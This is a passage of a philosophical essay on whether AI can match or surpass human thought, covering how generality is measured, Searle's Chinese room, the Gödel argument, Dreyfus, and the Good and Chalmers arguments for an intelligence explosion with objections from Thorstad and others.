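No average is right for every purpose. A task that needs several abilities at once may fail if any one of them is missing, which favours a heavy penalty for weak abilities. But systems can sometimes work round a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people give models very long texts to work from, so that a large working memory makes up for missing long-term memory. They call this a "capability contortion" and say that it is inefficient and fails when a task takes days or weeks. How far one ability can replace another therefore depends on the task.

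A single score also depends on which abilities are counted. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its equipment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensory and motor ability half of its score for generality. With that weighting, a program with full marks for reasoning but no body would get 0.5 out of 1, while a robot with half marks for reasoning and full marks for sensory and motor ability would get 0.75. If sensory and motor ability were left out, the program would score twice as high as the robot.

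Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total could mislead, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, gives no total. It divides thought into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and recording the percentage of people each system outperforms in each faculty.

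One paper describes a system above the human median in all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings. This is a strict standard. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten (½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024). Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be larger, but most people would still fail.

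These percentages suit the parity criterion because they compare machines directly with people. They cannot show an intelligence explosion, because a system slightly better than everyone in the sample and one a million times better would both score 100 per cent. The total used by Hendrycks and colleagues also stops at 100.

### Kelly's case against a single ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects ranking intelligence and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence has many dimensions. He thinks people picture it as a level of loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius further up and a superintelligence louder still. He compares this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish to humans, when every living species has been evolving for the same three billion years.

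Kelly challenges the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Zoologists have found striking differences in how animals think but no measure for ranking them. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Machines also already outperform people in some respects, as a calculator does in arithmetic. Kelly expects future machines to think in ways that no animal does, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

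Kelly also argues from engineering that a designer cannot make every feature of a product as good as possible, because improving one means giving up some of another. A mind that does everything will therefore do each thing less well than a specialist. Kelly concludes that machines will surpass people in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than any person, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

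Kelly is right that nobody has found a natural scale for ranking all minds. His examples also show a problem with the word "superhuman". People call a new machine superhuman when it solves problems they cannot, but it may simply be thinking differently. Some of his conclusions go too far, though. He asks what evidence there is that the human level is not the highest possible, but his own examples of the calculator and the search engine are evidence that it isn't, at least for arithmetic and memory.

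### When a machine is ahead on every dimension

A machine can outrank a person without a common scale if it is ahead on every relevant dimension. Similarly, a student who beats another in all ten subjects has the better results whatever weight a school gives to each subject. The school only needs to know which student did better in each one. Burnell and colleagues' profiles could support this kind of judgement about machines, because a system that outperformed nearly everyone in all ten faculties would be ahead of nearly everyone on any sensible average.

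"Smarter than humans" therefore still has a meaning if intelligence has many dimensions, as Kelly argues, but it is harder to achieve. His case then rests on the claim that trade-offs will prevent any one machine from achieving it. This is less convincing, because trade-offs apply to designs with the same resources, and a machine can use far more hardware and energy than a brain. A general system can also contain many specialist programs and call on the right one, so it doesn't need one method for everything. Combining programs is much easier than building one machine that can sprint, swim and climb stairs. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, so an AI with a calculator would count as good at arithmetic.

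Which abilities are relevant depends on the purpose of the comparison. If every ability counted, people would not be ahead of squirrels, which are better at remembering where they buried acorns. For the singularity, the abilities that matter most are probably those used in research and in building AI. A comparison can leave out memory for buried acorns, but it should probably include the ability to keep learning for months.

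When a machine is better than a person at some abilities and worse at others, the date at which it reaches parity depends on how those abilities are weighted. Suppose a machine scores 90 for reasoning and 30 for memory, a person scores 60 for both, and the machine gains 2 points a year in each. With equal weights, the two are level today. If reasoning counts for 60 per cent, the machine scores 66 and drew level three years ago. If reasoning counts for 40 per cent, the machine scores 54 and needs three more years. The machine matched the person in reasoning 15 years ago and will match them in memory 15 years from now, so different weights can put the date of parity anywhere in a 30-year period.

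Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of powerful AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One is "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research and development without human help. Such a system might still be weak in other areas, so AI could be improving itself while human thought was still ahead in those areas.

### Steady in one unit, exponential in another

Even with an agreed ranking, the numbers assigned to it can change the apparent shape of progress. Ord shows this with chess's Elo rating system, which is logarithmic. Each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. The table follows an engine that starts level with a player of fixed strength and gains 100 Elo points a year. The last column shows the engine's expected share of the game points, with a draw counting as half a point.

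| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds in the engine's favour | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The games are the same in every column, but progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds, while in the share of points it slows almost to a halt. Real chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo, and Ord criticises papers that conclude from this that progress in chess is merely linear. It is unclear which description is best, or whether there is a correct answer.

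The same ambiguity affects a dispute between Kelly and Kurzweil. Kelly asked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances through levels of a hierarchy, and that each level requires exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms than the last. On his account, exponential effort adds levels at a steady rate, which Kelly took as almost the opposite of an explosion. But nobody has shown that the levels are equal in size in any sense that matters. If each new level let a machine solve ten times as many problems, steady progress through the levels would be exponential progress in problems solved.

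Kelly also writes that there is no evidence that intelligence is growing exponentially "no matter how you measure it". That can't be right as stated, because any steadily rising score can be converted into an exponentially rising one by raising 2 to the power of that score. A better claim would be that no measure of intelligence is natural enough for "exponential" to mean much. This also follows more directly from his argument about dimensions.

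"Accelerating" therefore has no fixed meaning for intelligence until someone justifies a unit. Ord finds that a finite-time singularity is less sensitive to the choice of unit. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. For example, the curve 1/(10 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 10. Its base-10 logarithm climbs far more slowly, reaching only 2 when the curve reaches 100 and 4 when it reaches 10,000, but it also passes every finite level before t = 10. Switching between Elo and odds could turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it could not create or remove a singularity.

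### A singularity in the measure only

Some pairs of measures are not similar, and one of them can become infinite while the other stops at an ordinary number. Ord borrows a distinction from physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which the mathematics broke down at the event horizon. It took physicists decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, a product of the coordinates he had used, which other coordinates remove. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre, which Ord calls an essential one. (He does not mean the "essential singularity" of complex analysis.)

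His example for AI is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system does one task an hour and the percentage it gets right rises by one point a year.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
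| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The middle column shows the system improving at a constant rate until it makes no more mistakes in year 10. The last column describes the same system, but it follows 100/(10 − t), a curve with a finite-time singularity in year 10, so someone who saw only that column might think that a runaway was under way. Perfect reliability is rare but not paradoxical, and reaching it at one kind of task does not make the system infinitely intelligent.

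Ord applies this to the time horizon, a widely used measure of general AI capability from the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A system with a two-hour horizon at that rate succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI may need only minutes.

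Ord considers a system's horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, somewhat like a mean time between failures. In a simple model, a system with a 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task has a horizon of about 6.6 hours, because 0.9 to the power of 6.6 is about 0.5. If the chance of a mistake falls to 1 per cent, the horizon rises to about 69 hours, and at 0.1 per cent it is about 693. If the chance falls to zero, the horizon is infinite.

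A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable, for any length of time, at the kinds of task in METR's test, which Ord describes as routine professional work on a computer. It might still lack abilities that the test leaves out, such as creativity, continual learning or learning from few examples. Other systems might also be much better at the same kinds of work, solving harder problems with less computing power. METR could not observe an infinite horizon, because its longest tasks take people about 16 hours and it says its current test cannot measure longer horizons.

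The time horizon, which measures how long a task a system can finish, is still useful evidence of whether AI meets the parity criterion. A system that could reliably do a month of skilled work without help would have closed one of the most important gaps between AI and people. But a rapidly rising horizon may come from a steady fall in errors, so the shape of its curve is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Ord also doubts that finishing longer tasks would do much to shorten the generation time, the time it takes one AI system to produce an improved successor.

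## Whether a machine must think or only perform

The parity criterion compares human *thought* with artificial intelligence, which leaves open whether the machine must think too or only produce results as good as a thinking person's. METR counts a task as complete if the result is right, whatever happened inside the machine.

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could match people at every task and still not think. If he is right, machines might overtake human thought without thinking. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued instead that computers cannot match some human mental abilities. If any of them is right, artificial intelligence may never catch up with human thought.

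### The Chinese room

Searle introduced his argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) and set out its premises in a later version, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). He imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more symbols. He looks up their shapes in the book and passes back the symbols it prescribes. The symbols coming in are questions, though he does not know this, and the book is so good that his answers seem to come from a native speaker. Asked for his favourite colour, he might pass back the symbols for "blue" without knowing that he has named a colour.

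In this story the rule book is the program and Searle is the computer. He passes the Turing test in Chinese but understands no Chinese. If running the program does not give him understanding, he argues, it cannot give understanding to any other computer. The argument has three premises:

1. Programs are formal. They manipulate symbols according to rules that take no account of meaning.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about something.
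3. Manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.

It follows that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. Searle adds a fourth premise, that brains cause minds, and concludes that any artificial mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, which it could not get just by running a program.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as one, and he leaves open whether a silicon machine could think too. But his argument covers neural networks, the type of program behind today's leading AI systems. A single processor can compute, one step at a time, anything a network computes in parallel, and so could the man in the room.

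Most of the dispute is about the third premise. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. Other critics suggest connecting the computer to a robot's cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have some link to the things they stand for. Searle replies that the camera would only send the man more symbols.

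The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a better objection, made by the philosopher David Cole. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will not reflect Searle's memories or beliefs. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence against it. This is a serious gap in Searle's argument, although it does not show that anyone in the room understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls the debate inconclusive, which seems fair.

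### Searle against Kurzweil

Searle used the argument against Kurzweil in April 1999, when he reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. Even if computers did everything Kurzweil predicted, he said, that would have no bearing on whether they were conscious. Deep Blue could examine 200 million chess positions a second, while a good player might consider a few hundred in all. But Searle argued that a man in a "Chess Room" could follow the same kind of program and win without ever learning that his symbols stood for chess pieces.

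Searle distinguished two senses of "intelligence". In the psychological sense, he is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks, and a computer has no intelligence at all. In the other sense, which depends on how people use and interpret the machine, a computer is more intelligent than a person if it gives better results. He thought it "perfectly legitimate" to say in this sense that a chess computer has more intelligence than Kasparov. Searle could therefore accept that AI had met the parity criterion, provided nobody took this as a claim about minds.

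He also accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach would not digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious.

Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man in the room is only the central processing unit. Kurzweil wrote that he himself understands English, although none of his neurons does. He added that a program able to answer convincingly would have to be as complex as a brain, and that people would soon notice if something did not really understand a language. On the pizza, he wrote that a well-designed artificial stomach could digest it, and that he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain's causal powers, not a simulation.

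Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" is ambiguous. A pocket calculator matches or beats him at producing the answers to sums, but it does not produce the conscious thoughts he has while doing them. He is right about the ambiguity, and the example of an artificial stomach does not help Kurzweil's case, because the stomach would digest food by chemistry and not by running a program.

But the comparison with digestion also assumes something Searle still has to prove, that thinking is more like digestion than arithmetic. A simulated stomach doesn't digest pizza, but a simulated calculator does give correct sums. Searle would reject the calculator example too, since he held that a circuit does arithmetic only because people interpret its voltages as numbers.

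If his argument is sound, it defeats some claims about the singularity and leaves others untouched.

| Claim | If Searle is right |
|---|---|
| Machines will do all intellectual work better than people | Unaffected |
| Machines will design better machines, faster and faster | Unaffected |
| Unenhanced people will be unable to follow technical progress | Unaffected |
| Computers will "wake up", as Vinge expected | Running a program would not be enough |
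| People will live on as software | False, because a program alone has no mind |
| People will survive the gradual replacement of their neurons | Possible, if the new parts have the same causal powers |

Searle's argument is most damaging to the idea of uploading. Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book that people would become "software, not hardware". On Searle's view, a person who gave up their brain for a program would be dead, even though the program's replies to their friends would indicate that the transfer had worked.

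In 2014 Searle applied his view that computers have no minds to the question of whether they are dangerous. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes his claim that superintelligent computers killing people "all by themselves" is "not a real danger", because they have no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes a narrower version, about computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". The narrower claim follows from his view, since a machine without a mind has no intentions, but the broader one does not, because a program can act without intentions, as a computer virus does when it spreads.

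### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas's argument is different in kind because it concerns what a machine can produce. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, relies on a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a computer could derive theorems one by one. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

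1. Suppose a machine can produce every mathematical truth that a certain person can establish. It works by fixed rules, so its results are the theorems of some formal system, S.
2. If S is strong enough for simple arithmetic, it contains a formula, G, which in effect means "This formula is unprovable in S."
3. If S proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. But that is the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent.
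4. If S is consistent, therefore, it cannot prove G. That is exactly what G states, so G is true.
5. The person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. The machine can never prove it, so it does not match the person after all.

Engineers could add G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged system would have a new unprovable formula. Lucas concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. In his retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) says he wrote the original paper after Turing's 1950 article on machine intelligence, to show that minds are not Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

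Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can reproduce. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is correct, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. No machine could then meet the parity criterion, at least if it covers every cognitive ability.

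The standard reply to the fifth step is that the person has shown only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, which S can also prove. To conclude that G itself is true, the person must know that S is consistent, and S is supposed to include all of that person's own mathematical reasoning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared.

Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If people are consistent machines, then like S they can't prove their own consistency. Lucas's argument requires people to have some special insight into their own consistency, and there is little sign that they do. The logician Gottlob Frege believed that his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction.

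Lucas answered that people are not simply inconsistent machines, because they treat their contradictions as mistakes and correct them. Many people do, but a programmer can also write a program that withdraws a claim when it finds a contradiction. People who try to be consistent also may not know whether they have succeeded.

Even a sound version of the argument might matter little. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Other people can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas was less intelligent than they were.

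Lucas's argument implies only that a consistent machine cannot prove its own formula G, which for a large AI system would be far too long for anyone to read. The argument sets no limit on ordinary mathematics, where the leading AI systems now do expert work. Their success does not refute Lucas, but it suggests that his limit has had no practical effect so far. Computers can even check the reasoning that leads to G, as Natarajan Shankar showed in 1986 with a machine-checked proof of Gödel's theorem.

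### Skill without rules

Dreyfus expected computers to have trouble with everyday understanding. He made his case in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and at greater length in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that formal rules for manipulating symbols cannot capture key features of human mental life.

Dreyfus's argument starts from skill. A learner driver might change gear whenever the speedometer reaches a certain number, while an experienced driver goes by the feel of the car rather than a rule. Rules also need interpreting, because a rule about when to brake has exceptions, and a rule about those exceptions has more exceptions. He thought that people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, which give them a sense of what matters in a situation. A computer with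 only rules would have to store and search an endless list of facts.

Dreyfus observed in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to MacHack, a program written at MIT. His critics enjoyed the loss, although he had only been describing the programs of the day. Deep Blue, which won by sheer search, later showed that he could be right about how people play and still be a poor guide to what machines could do.

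Dreyfus was more successful in predicting the failure of programs that relied on handwritten rules for language and common sense. Researchers worked on them for decades and never produced one that could converse freely. The systems that can do so now are neural networks that learned from examples. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) had pointed out that Dreyfus's argument leaves room for such machines, because Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that does not follow symbolic rules. Chalmers made a similar point about Penrose, arguing that if the brain relies on special quantum processes, engineers might be able to build machines that use them too.

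The success of networks trained mainly on text counts against the stronger claim that a machine needs a body to use language sensibly. A machine may still need a body for manual skills, but the parity criterion is about thought.

### The argument from complexity

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith updated the case against human-level AI in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the living body with its brain, which constantly changes and responds to its surroundings in new ways. In their view, mathematicians cannot write equations that predict such a system adequately, and a computer can run only what mathematics can describe. They conclude that no computer can have human-level intelligence.

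Their first premise is plausible, since nobody can predict what a person will say in an hour's time. But the conclusion also requires the premise that a machine must model human intelligence to match its results. A machine can hold a good conversation by giving any of many sensible replies, without predicting what a particular person would have said.

In a 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith claimed that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue in full generality, and that machine learning would not solve the problem. Leading AI systems now converse fluently on almost any subject, which is much more than most readers would have expected from the argument. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that these systems still have not mastered dialogue in full generality. But if no conversation, however good, would count as evidence against their claim, it is no longer much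 help in predicting when machines will catch up in practice.

Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, makes a related argument from neuroscience. Like the minority at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described, he thinks a single neuron does far more than futurists assume. He compares this to space travel, where rockets reached the edge of the solar system while astronomers kept finding that the universe was larger. His argument is a good objection to predicting when AI will reach human level by counting components. But AI has advanced without copying the brain, and Loeb expected networks of "1950s style neurons" to make whole professions obsolete.

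Other critics point to qualities they think machines lack. Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, list curiosity, intuition, purpose, joy, judgment and humour among others. They give an example from the search for gravitational waves. A detector in Washington state picked up what looked like two neutron stars merging, but software had rejected the matching signal in Louisiana because of a glitch, and a third detector in Italy was in a blind spot. The physicist Reed Essick decided the data deserved another look and found the missing signal.

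The example shows good human judgment, but it does not support the conclusion that AI by itself "will never entirely replace human intelligence", because programmers could set the software to recheck rejected data whenever another detector reports an event. The list also mixes two kinds of quality. Curiosity and judgment affect results because they influence which questions a researcher pursues, but joy may make the research worth doing without improving it.

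### What performance leaves out

Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong and that a machine with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have a mind. But his case for an intelligence explosion does not depend on this view, because he defines intelligence as behaviour and dispositions to behave, measured by a system's physical outputs. Systems with superintelligent outputs, such as better chip designs, would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or understood anything.

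The reply works against Searle because he grants that a machine could perform as well as a person. It would fail if consciousness were nonphysical and affected what people can do, because people might then have abilities that no physical machine could copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for this strong form of dualism but does not consider the matter settled.

Another objection to defining thought by behaviour is that the definition might include machines that only recite. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length and looks up the next line. Nobody could build it. If each of a hundred successive words had only ten sensible continuations, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine with the same range must work out its replies using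 far less storage. On a short test, though, a machine could do well by memorising the answers, so performance is good evidence of ability only when the problems are new.

The parity criterion works better if "thought" means what a machine can do rather than its mental states. Vinge and Kurzweil both expected machines to change the pace of technology, which depends on what machines do. Performance can also be tested, while the criterion has no test for mental states. Searle pointed out that he could program his own computer to print "I am conscious", and a much better program would only print a more persuasive version of the same claim.

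Judging the singularity by performance alone leaves out whether anyone conscious would be left to benefit. Vinge hoped that people would become their own successors, and Kurzweil that they would extend their minds a millionfold. If Searle is right and people moved into software, every measure of output could keep rising with no conscious people left.

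## The argument from human-level machines to an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the observation that people design machines by thinking, so a machine that performs as well as a thinking person should be able to design machines too. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Machine design is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

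Good's argument, which Gizmodo calls "a simple and elegant proof", starts with a machine far better than any person, whereas a machine at parity is only our equal. Suppose the best machine that human engineers could ever build has an ability of 100, and they build it. If it designs machines exactly as well as they do, the best it can build is also 100, so it cannot improve on itself. If it designs better than they do, it can build a machine they never could, say one of 105, which is also better than itself. In practice the engineers would probably not have reached their limit, so an equal machine could still make improvements, but only up to that same limit.

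Good also compared his machine with individuals, but large teams build the leading AI systems. A machine could outdo every member of a team without matching what the team can do together.

Good also thought that the designers of such a machine would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Training networks on data has so far made much of that understanding unnecessary, as it did with Allen's complexity brake. If the next improvements come the same way, they will depend more on hardware and data, and less on a brilliant designer, than Good supposed.

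### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers restated the argument so that critics could see which premise they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
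2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it. A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk complained, in a piece for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, that Chalmers refused to define his terms. The published version defines them, but only by comparison with human intelligence, so it assumes that minds can be compared.

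The timetable is cautious, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, since the argument would then be trivially true. For example, if better machines turned out to be no better at designing machines, that would make the amplification premise false and would not count as a defeater.

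Prinz (2013) pointed out that AI++ is therefore only as likely as the absence of defeaters. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation, or active prevention, the most likely obstacle. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such machines, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

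Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. First, the brain is a machine, and a close enough simulation of it would behave as a person does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck. Neither argument implies a date, and in 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He also doubted that anyone would build it by writing the program directly, a view that has held up well.

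### Whether the method extends past the human level

The parity criterion assumes equivalence, so the dispute is about the other two premises. Chalmers defends extension by appealing to what he calls an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Making a brain simulation more exact would not make it more intelligent either. Engineers who reached parity by simulating a brain could therefore get stuck at that level, although the simulation might help them find another method.

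Machine learning looks extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Critics would have to argue that people are already close to the upper limit of intelligence, or that there is no easy way to go beyond the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached such a limit. Chess engines and calculators already outperform people in their own fields, which supports his view there.

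A system that only imitates human writing might never get far beyond the best human writers. One way past this limit is to learn from practice with automatic feedback. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo started from a large store of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none, and within three days of playing against itself it was far better than any person. It could do this because a computer can score a game of Go instantly and without error. Computers can also check programs and formal proofs automatically, so surpassing people this way is most plausible in programming and mathematics, and less so where nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is right.

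Machines left to improve themselves without such checks have done badly. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews the attempts and finds that most level off quickly. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. When developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones, the models gradually lose variety and quality, an effect known as model collapse.

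Zhang and colleagues explain this with an idea of von Neumann's. He thought that automata below a critical size could build only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it could each build a more complex one, in a process that could become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models face a similar threshold, where they must simulate their own operation well enough to choose useful changes. They also distinguish weak self-improvement, where a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework, from the strong form, where it gets better at improving itself. They find no deployed system that has convincingly achieved the strong form.

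Zhang and colleagues' evidence of levelling off is better than their explanation for it. People have built AI without a complete description of their own brains, and a machine could likewise train and test a separate successor instead of rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues do limit their claim to complete and autonomous self-improvement, and they call introspection only a candidate requirement. The need for outside feedback need not prevent improvement, since human science also depends on outside evidence, but it does make the pace of improvement depend on the pace of testing.

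### The proportionality thesis

Amplification is the step from a more intelligent machine to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers imagines a first machine more intelligent than its creators. It creates a second that is more intelligent by a similar ratio, the second creates a third, and the sequence eventually reaches AI++. This step requires the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

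Chalmers suggests that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious way the thesis could fail. A gain of 10 per cent in one generation might lead to 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. The table compares that case with a steady gain of 10 per cent per generation, with both starting from 1.

| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
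| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

Both paths begin with the same machine, but one passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation, while the other never gets more than about 21 per cent above it. An observer who saw AI build one better AI would therefore learn very little about whether an explosion had begun. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for both cases, including those where the gains quickly die out.

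Even with a steady gain of 10 per cent per generation, the speed of growth depends on how long each generation takes. The hundredfold gain takes about half a century if each generation takes a year, but less than a year if each takes a week. Chalmers expects the later steps to be quick because the machines will run on much faster hardware than the brain, but that is a further premise and not part of the proportionality thesis.

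The thesis received little attention at first. None of the 27 authors who commented on Chalmers's paper for a journal's special issue focused on the thesis. Chalmers's own evidence for it is thin, and he relies mainly on comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in design ability determined whether the result was a computer or nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that it is not evidence about the fortieth generation. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. It is not obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, or that his machines could design anything themselves.

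These criticisms are right about the example. Chalmers can still reply that the thesis need not hold without limit, because he restricts it to machines of some suitable type and to the number of generations needed to reach superintelligence. But he offers no evidence for this more modest claim either.

### An explosion without general intelligence

Chalmers also shows how to make the argument without a general measure of intelligence, which would answer critics such as Kelly who doubt that one exists. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that people can create systems with more G than they have, and that a system with 10 per cent more G than another can create systems with at least 10 per cent more G than the other can. H is something people care about, and a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H, so if G explodes, H will too.

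His example of G is programming ability, and H could be a particular kind of reasoning. The link between G and H can be indirect. For instance, being good at design probably does not make a system happy, but a sufficiently good designer might be able to create happy systems.

The argument no longer needs a single scale for all minds, but it still needs proportionality to hold for programming ability. That is open to doubt, because a better programmer writes the code for an experiment faster, but someone must still choose the right experiment and wait for the result. If most progress in AI comes from those other steps, greater programming ability does not by itself lead to further gains in programming ability.

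Chalmers notes that the loop could in principle start below the human level. A system inferior to people overall, but able to design a slightly better system of the same kind, could lead to systems that surpass them. Like the "Recursive AI" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, it could start an explosion before AI matches people overall. Chalmers thought people were the clearest actual case of a system able to start such a loop.

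### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. An intelligence explosion has to multiply intelligence many times over, and quickly. At 2 per cent growth a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubled every two years, the same gain would take about 20 years.

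He begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Very few things grow at such rates for long, so he thinks the claim starts with a low probability. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead. This argument fairly puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, but it adds no evidence about AI research. How low the starting probability should be is also disputable, since nobody has seen machines do most of the work of designing their successors.

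His next objection, that good ideas become harder to find, has the best evidence. Researchers make the easier discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones for later. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while crop yields grew more slowly.

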